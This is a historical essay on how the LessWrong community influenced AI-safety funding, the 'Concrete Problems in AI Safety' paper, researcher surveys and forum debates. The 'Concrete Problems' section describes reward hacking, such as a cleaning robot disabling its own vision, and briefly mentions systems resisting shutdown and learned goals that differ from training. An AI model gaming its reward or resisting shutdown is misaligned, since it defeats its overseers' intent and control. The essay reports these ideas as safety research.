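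But Karnofsky gave the community a great deal of credit. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. Shulman's reasoning particularly impressed him. He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) before joining Open Philanthropy and who introduced him to other people's views. Karnofsky considered his social circle a minor influence, though most people are poor judges of how much their friends influence them.

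The order of events fits the view that influence had passed to institutions. Karnofsky had known the argument since 2007 and had read most of the Sequences, but did not act on it until an Oxford philosopher, a Berkeley professor and a room full of researchers took it seriously. By his own account, Bostrom had mainly restated what MIRI had been saying for years without much success.

Salamon could reply that by 2013 he had had years of contact with the community, including a long public argument on its forum. That argument had made his doubts precise enough for later events to resolve. A funder starting from nothing in 2014 might not have found Shulman or Beckstead.

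LessWrong was already becoming less important to the people he was talking to. In October 2013 he met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's plans. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he needed to write up the open problems in friendly AI quickly, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft." Yudkowsky had founded the forum partly to find people who could work on those problems.

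### Where the money went

By August 2015 several people from the community were working for GiveWell or advising it. Muehlhauser had left MIRI to become a research analyst at GiveWell. Its scientific advisers included Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who had read a draft of Karnofsky's critique in 2012. GiveWell estimated that MIRI and FHI each had only about $1 million a year to spend.

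Karnofsky worried briefly that Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had left no room for another funder. Open Philanthropy added money to FLI's programme that summer and hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. In 2016 Karnofsky declared AI risk an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy. Most of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, and his wife Cari Tuna, who had also read the 2012 draft. The main grants to the end of 2017 were:

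| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell | $5.6 million |
| 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | FHI | $2.0 million |
| 2017 | Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal | $2.4 million |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |

OpenAI received about two-thirds of this money and MIRI about a tenth. Open Philanthropy still had strong reservations about MIRI's research when it made the 2016 grant, but the second grant was worth $1.25 million a year, more than MIRI's annual budget two years earlier. Bengio, who had suspected that AI progress would stall, now had funding to study AI safety.

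OpenAI was not an obvious candidate for charity, because its founders had already announced $1 billion in funding. Karnofsky joined its board as part of the arrangement, and Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the money. Amodei was working at OpenAI by then. He later co-founded Anthropic, which Karnofsky eventually joined, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

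These grants are a very large example of the community's influence, and they went mostly to institutions. They also repeat a problem from DeepMind's early history. Karnofsky had come to accept that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, but his largest grant on the subject went to OpenAI, which was trying to build it. A seat on the board might have made OpenAI more careful, but the grant also gave a respected funder's approval to a competitor in the race Bostrom had warned about.

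In April 2017, when the forum was close to its lowest point, LessWrong members were discussing a post called *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. More readers might have produced better criticism, but Open Philanthropy had already made the grant. Karnofsky had brought his reasoning to the forum in 2012 and asked for a reply. By 2017 he had his own staff and advisers, and less need to consult the forum.

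### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 six researchers, none of whom worked for MIRI or FHI, published a list of safety problems that people could start testing on existing AI systems. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. John Schulman worked at OpenAI, Steinhardt was at Stanford, and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, in which a designer has one thing in mind and the system does something harmful and unexpected. They thought discussions of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative, and that nobody had to imagine one to see the problem. Their main example was a robot that cleans offices:

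- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster, and its goal includes nothing about vases.
- **Reward hacking.** If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** People can't check every decision, so the robot has to learn from occasional feedback to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
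- **Distributional shift.** Methods that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The community had been writing for years about systems with the wrong goal, a problem that causes both side effects and reward hacking. On side effects, Amodei and colleagues cited *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, which Stuart Armstrong of FHI had posted on LessWrong in 2012. They described reward hacking as a broader form of "wireheading", in which a system tampers with whatever measures its success, and noted that MIRI had studied this. They also proposed "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would expose a system trying to cheat, which were similar to something Tallinn had asked for in 2011.

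But the idea of reward hacking had other sources. Economists already had Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. In one earlier experiment, a program that imitated evolution had to design a circuit to keep time, but it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

The section on scalable oversight in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" draws heavily on an essay Christiano published on Medium. The paper also credits informal posts by Christiano and Steinhardt as an inspiration. This is good evidence that ideas could reach a research paper from a personal blog without passing through LessWrong.

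In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) credit the 2016 paper with turning the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical programme. This is fair for about three of the paper's five problems. Safe exploration and distributional shift came mostly from ordinary machine learning, where both already had a large literature.

### From a forum post to an experiment

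Side effects are the best example of what the six researchers added. If designers penalised the robot for every difference between the room now and the room when it started, it would try to stop anyone else from changing the room. They could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can also cause damage, since a robot carrying a heavy box may drop it if it suddenly stops acting.

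Another idea was to limit the robot's "empowerment", a measure of how precisely its actions control what happens next. But a robot could have enormous power and still score low. If it could cut off the electricity to a million homes by pressing a button, it would score only one bit, because its only choices are to press or not.

After explaining why the simple solutions fail, Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment that a graduate student could start on without having any opinion about superintelligence. A simulated robot has to move a block past a set of vases. The experimenters rearrange the vases each time and see whether the robot learns to avoid them without being told to.

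The translation almost certainly needed people inside the laboratories. Armstrong had posted his question on LessWrong near the peak of the forum's activity and had asked for help in the title, but four years later the problem was still open. Many people on the forum could discuss it, but few knew which experiments current systems made possible, and a post there would not have had the authority of Google Brain and OpenAI.

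"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also needed people with ties to both the community and machine learning, such as Christiano and Steinhardt. One of FLI's grants partly funded Christiano's work, so some of Musk's money went into the paper. Its acknowledgements list Karnofsky, Beckstead, Dewey and MIRI's Jessica Taylor for discussions, and Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever and Victoria Krakovna for detailed comments. By 2016 this network could do much of what a forum does, at least for its members.

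"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions mostly in passing that a system might resist being switched off, the possibility that makes a wrong goal so dangerous in Bostrom's book. Readers could reasonably wonder how much they could learn about controlling a machine more intelligent than its designers from a robot that learns to avoid vases. Amodei and colleagues expected the same basic problems to grow more important as AI improved, but they didn't argue for this at length. A good public forum would have helped test that assumption.

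Critics have also found the list too narrow for current systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases and points to difficulties that such frameworks don't adequately address.

The subject did become respectable. In *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), Andrus, Dean and colleagues still called AI safety a young field with no conference of its own, but they reported regular workshops and panels at the main machine learning conferences. Roytburg and Miller later counted 2,874 papers on safety alone at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers partly by keywords, so many of these probably have little to do with catastrophic risk.

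### What AI researchers believed

Surveys show more directly whether researchers accepted the argument, but the early ones were mostly about dates. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median estimate was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and the experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years later.

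In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences the year before. About one in five replied, or 352 people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the results. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run outcome would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Nearly half wanted society to prioritize safety research more.

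Grace also showed them a short version of Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give you exactly what you ask for, not what you want. About 39% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But fewer than one in ten thought it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

A larger survey in 2023 again included a question about Russell's argument. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 54% now put the problem in one of the top two categories, and 57% thought it harder than other AI problems. Respondents still didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems.

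No survey from before 2014 asked the same question, so nobody can measure how much Bostrom's book or the Puerto Rico conference changed researchers' opinions. The increase by 2023 is also hard to attribute to the community, because ChatGPT had come out by then and made powerful AI much easier to imagine. The 2016 respondents resemble the researchers Karnofsky had heard about in San Francisco three years earlier, in that many had no strong argument against the danger but most preferred to work on something else.

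## What a shared forum supplied: recruits and cumulative argument

By November 2016, AI risk had rich funders, a well-known book from Oxford and a list of experiments that Google researchers had helped write. Anna Salamon still thought the community had lost something it would need. Her post, *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, makes the best case that fragmentation did harm. She warned readers to be somewhat suspicious of her conclusion, because she used to think differently and couldn't fully explain what had changed her mind.

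### Salamon's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Humanity faces a "deadly puzzle" and probably won't survive it without unusually good thinking. People have to solve the technical problems of AI safety, and also understand the wider world well enough to notice unexpected ways out.
2. A small community can help. Salamon admitted that this sounded like hubris, but she thought the new respectability of AI risk counted as a track record. Small circles have often made progress together. Even if somebody already has the relevant knowledge, a fairly small group still has to combine it and apply it to AI.
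3. The group has to build on its own earlier work. That takes a conversation in which people share terms, take some points as settled, and have to respond when somebody finds a mistake.
4. A conversation like this needs common reading. LessWrong used to provide it, but by 2016 a rationalist meeting four others could no longer assume that they had all read a particular post.
5. Individuals have too little reason to provide it themselves, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

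The last step explains how the community could lose something nearly all its members valued. A writer who starts a blog gets her own readers and her own rules. If she posts on the forum instead, everyone else gains a little, because they can answer her where others will see it. She would give up her own readers and rules for only a small part of that benefit, so she may sensibly leave, and so may everyone else. One member wrote in the comments that she used to correct small errors on LessWrong but stopped because she thought she had more important work. She had come to believe this was a mistake, because a community learns to check its arguments through such corrections.

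Salamon asked people to post on LessWrong as a "civic virtue" and promised to do so herself. She preferred LessWrong to the Effective Altruism Forum because LessWrong's members could discuss almost anything and link easily to the Sequences.

Another member thought she was worrying too much, since good essays still got around. He gave the example of "Crony Beliefs", which many rationalists had read without a central site. He was told that an essay can reach most people without anyone knowing who has read it. A critic needs to know that her readers have seen the essay and will press its author to reply if her objection is good.

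Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose each rationalist has an 80% chance of having read any given essay, which would be excellent circulation. The chance that all five people in a room have read it is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. If the discussion depends on three essays, the chance is 0.8¹⁵, or about one in 28. Friends tend to read the same things, so the true odds would be better. But the odds still fall with every essay an argument relies on, and an argument that builds on earlier work relies on many.

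### What the commenters said

One sceptic questioned the second step. He seriously doubted that rationalists were wise enough to justify talking to each other at the expense of reading and talking to outsiders. He saw an obvious "cultish" temptation to think they were, and would attribute the proposal to that temptation unless he saw strong evidence otherwise. Someone replied that economists mostly cite each other too, and economics has survived. That's a fair reply, but economists also have to deal with governments, businesses and data that can prove them wrong, while nobody had yet built the kind of AI that worried the rationalists.

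One commenter thought LessWrong had been good at spreading ideas, but that people had done most of the original thinking in smaller groups that met in person. If he was right, the community lost readers more than ideas when the forum declined. Another thought it was too early for a single conversation, because nobody yet had enough evidence about how AI systems would work. He preferred to test his ideas in practice and come back if they held up.

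Several writers gave reasons that support Salamon's explanation of the problem but suggest that her remedy, an appeal to virtue, might not work. When a small blogger copies an essay to a large site, search engines tend to rank the large site's copy and treat the original as a duplicate. Readers also have less reason to visit the blog if everything good on it also appears elsewhere. One blogger who supported Salamon said that good writers tend to be low on civic virtue because creative work conflicts with it.

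Another observer noted that LessWrong had produced two "rising stars" after Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares, and that both mostly stopped posting some time after MIRI recruited them. The forum thus supplied MIRI with two successive directors and, in doing so, lost two of its best authors. This is good evidence that influence passed to institutions.

### Where effective altruists came from

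In 2014, 31% of respondents to the effective altruism movement's own survey had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. In 2020 the figure was 8.2%. If the number of members who came from LessWrong stayed the same, the movement growing to about 3.8 times its 2014 size (31 ÷ 8.2) could explain the entire fall.

A constant 310 would not be very reassuring, because the survey covers everyone in the movement, including people who joined years earlier. It would mean that LessWrong was bringing in only enough newcomers to replace the people who left. If LessWrong had added 50 people a year for six years and nobody had left, the movement would have had to grow about 7.4 times for the share to drop to 8.2%.

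It's unclear how much the movement grew. Google searches for its name peaked in 2017 and then fell to roughly their 2015 level, but the number of local groups kept rising. The early surveys also recruited many of their respondents through LessWrong, which probably inflated LessWrong's share. If the true share in 2014 was 20%, growth of 2.4 times would be enough to explain its fall.

Slate Star Codex made up for some of the loss. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* shows LessWrong's share falling from 12% in 2018 to 9.6% in 2019, while Slate Star Codex's rose from 5% to 6.8%. Their combined share barely changed, from 17% to 16.4%, though the survey's answer options differed between the two years, so small differences mean little. The combined share is still only about half of LessWrong's in 2014.

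By then newcomers were arriving by other routes. According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 17.1% of the people who joined that year first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 16.5% from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 15.2% from podcasts. Of the podcast listeners who gave written answers, 59% named Sam Harris. If that share holds for all the podcast listeners, his podcast introduced about 9% of the year's recruits.

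These figures suggest that a movement can replace a forum as a way of getting attention. They are weaker evidence that this holds for AI risk, because many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare. A podcast listener who starts donating for malaria nets doesn't replace a LessWrong reader who would have become an AI safety researcher.

### What drew people towards work on AI risk

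A more relevant survey covers longtermists, people who prioritize protecting humanity's long-term future, often by working on AI risk. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people in autumn 2020, most of them involved or interested in such work. Open Philanthropy mainly invited people its staff or advisers already knew and considered promising.

Respondents rated 34 organisations, written works, groups and websites by how much each had helped or hindered them in doing good. Open Philanthropy converted the answers into points. For example, "helped me to have positive impact" was worth 3 points and "slightly hindered my positive impact" was worth −1. If someone ticked both for the same influence, it received the average, 1 point. Respondents could use the strongest positive rating only three times. The survey also asked open questions about what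 had mattered most in their lives, to catch anything that wasn't on the list.

Rose found that the works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the most important influences on every measure, along with 80,000 Hours, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and a few others. LessWrong, OpenAI, and the Center for Applied Rationality were in a second tier that did well on some measures and worse on others.

Open Philanthropy also sorted the respondents by how they had first met these ideas. The two sets of results give quite different pictures of the four sources:

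| Source | As a first contact | As an influence overall |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | More common than among effective altruists in general | Second tier |
| Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction | More common than among effective altruists in general | No separate result; Yudkowsky's works as a whole were in the top tier |
| Slate Star Codex | Less common than a class at school or university (4%) | Not named in either tier |
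| Bostrom's works | Less common than a class at school or university (4%) | Top tier |

Bostrom seems to have persuaded many people who had first heard of these ideas elsewhere. Karnofsky, for example, knew the argument for years before *Superintelligence* helped to change his mind. People more often first met the ideas through LessWrong or the fan fiction than through Bostrom. The forum may therefore have helped his book by giving people a reason to read it, even though those readers wouldn't credit the forum.

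LessWrong's place in the second tier probably understates its contribution, because most of the influence the survey recorded dates from 2015 to 2018, which includes the forum's worst years. Someone who read the Sequences on LessWrong could also have credited either the site or its founder. The same problem affects the first contacts. If someone heard about the Harry Potter story from a friend, read it, and then spent a great deal of time on LessWrong, the survey counted the story as the first contact.

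Forums and local groups got only 10–20% of the points, compared with 60–70% for organisations and 20–30% for written works. When respondents could also name individuals, conversations and personal advice got about 30% of the credit. No individual introduced more than two of the respondents to the ideas. A network of friends could do much of a forum's recruiting, but only among people who already knew someone in it.

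The survey also gives some support to the view that dispersal helped. Respondents reported negative feelings and harmful effects more often for organisations, works and forums with rationalist ideas than for others, though there were exceptions. Open Philanthropy surveyed only people who had stayed, so the results leave out anyone whom LessWrong had put off completely.

For the same reason, the survey can't measure how many people never became interested because the forum was quiet. Respondents typically came to the advisers' attention two to four years after first hearing of the ideas, so someone who might have found a busy LessWrong in 2017 would only just have begun to appear among the candidates by 2020. On this evidence, the forum was an important source of recruits for work on AI risk, and the field probably lost some people because of its decline, but nobody can say how many.

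### The relaunch

Salamon's appeal did little by itself. Volunteers had tried several times to improve the old site, which ran on a modified copy of Reddit's software. Each expected to make a few small changes and gave up within weeks. Meanwhile, one persistent troll could open a new account in about ten seconds. Moderators could ban each account, but they couldn't reverse the votes it had already cast.

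Relaunching LessWrong in late 2017 took about two people working full-time for a year. This fits Salamon's point that individuals get too little of the value they create. But the solution was to pay staff, as an institute would, and it's not obvious why the community couldn't have done that in 2014. One person involved later said that everyone who felt responsible for the site had been extremely busy.

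The relaunch came closest to testing Salamon's belief that a common site would bring back a common conversation. The team had asked Yudkowsky to publish his book *Inadequate Equilibria* on the site to attract people early on. *Data Analysis of LW* shows that by 2019 more new users were voting and reading each month than ever before, though some were old members with new accounts. The typical post had also doubled in length, to around 1,000 words.

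But far fewer commenters had come back. About 30% of new users returned in the month after they joined, much as in the past, but only about 5% were still active after three months, compared with around 20% before. The site's analyst had little confidence in these figures. The relaunched site was good at publishing essays but much less good at sustaining the discussion Salamon had wanted.

Comment counts alone are an unfair measure of the site, since a dozen careful replies can be worth more than a hundred quick ones. The team also didn't want growth that lowered quality, so it hid view counts from writers because it feared they would start writing clickbait.

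By September 2019, 23 later posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, including the plan for the relaunch, had linked to Salamon's own post. Members had evidently read her argument, answered it and acted on it, as she had hoped. But the forum could also be inward-looking. Most of the 23 posts were about how the community should hold discussions or organise itself, four were about the welfare of wild animals, and none mentioned AI in its title.

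A member of the team admitted in 2019 that it had not yet found a "definite and scalable mechanism" for producing intellectual progress. That summer, however, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors had published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a notable work that came out both as a paper and as a series of posts on the site. They asked whether an AI system might develop goals that differ from the ones its designers trained it to pursue. Hubinger later joined Anthropic and led experiments there on closely related dangers. His career connects the forum to a laboratory, but a laboratory could have hired him on the strength of the paper alone.

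A public forum may also have become less useful to laboratories since then. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that from around 2022, as companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI turned their research into products, they restricted what staff could publish or post online. The people who know the most advanced systems best are now often the least free to discuss them. Reviving a website can't lift those restrictions, but a busy forum before 2017 could have drawn more on researchers who were still fairly free to talk.

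### The risk of thinking alike

A community that shares its terms, reading and assumptions can build arguments quickly, but it can also build them on a mistake that nobody inside it notices. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues raised a broader version of this concern in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They described AI safety as a community where recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Salamon wanted recruitment and research to support each other in this way because she trusted the community's basic ideas, but someone who doubts those ideas may see the arrangement as a way of producing agreement.

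The old forum provides some evidence for this criticism. Members often told newcomers to "read the Sequences" instead of answering them. One commenter on *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* complained that people who followed this advice too often found their objection already posted under the original essay, with no reply. He thought this was why outsiders took LessWrong for a cult. Unanswered objections are a serious problem for Salamon's case, because she valued the forum as a place where people had to answer criticism.

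Another member defended the practice, saying that most of the objections he had seen were unoriginal and that pointing people to the Sequences saved a lot of time. But original objections did sometimes get serious replies. After he wrote about Savage's theorem, which shows that anyone whose choices follow certain rules will act as if they assigned probabilities to events, somebody replied with a thoughtful series of posts arguing that people shouldn't always use probability. Both commenters could be right, since a forum can treat a few interesting critics well and most others badly.

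People who disagreed could also leave. One commenter said he couldn't get excited about the rationalist community because it had turned out to be an "AI doomsday cult", and he thought climate change, war and ordinary irrationality were more urgent. The reply was that members didn't have to accept the argument about AI, but they did have to accept that caring about it wasn't weird. That rule is reasonable for a discussion group, but if it drives away the people who find the argument strange, agreement among those who remain is poor evidence that the argument is right.

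But LessWrong also hosted serious criticism. Karnofsky published his attack on the Singularity Institute there in 2012, and Grace posted her doubts about a rapid intelligence explosion in 2014. People in AI safety also held differing views. One researcher recalled that before he read *Superintelligence*, he had already started working on the subject, knew of MIRI's approach and didn't like it. He had arrived with a better feel for how numerical algorithms behave.

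Fragmentation probably didn't make the community more open, either. Many of its discussions moved to places where outsiders couldn't read the arguments or object to them. When a friend asked one member how to interest rationalists in a new book, the member suggested a post on LessWrong. But so few people read the site by then that he also offered to use his own position in the community to help. He said that without an insider, the friend would have struggled even to find out whom to approach.
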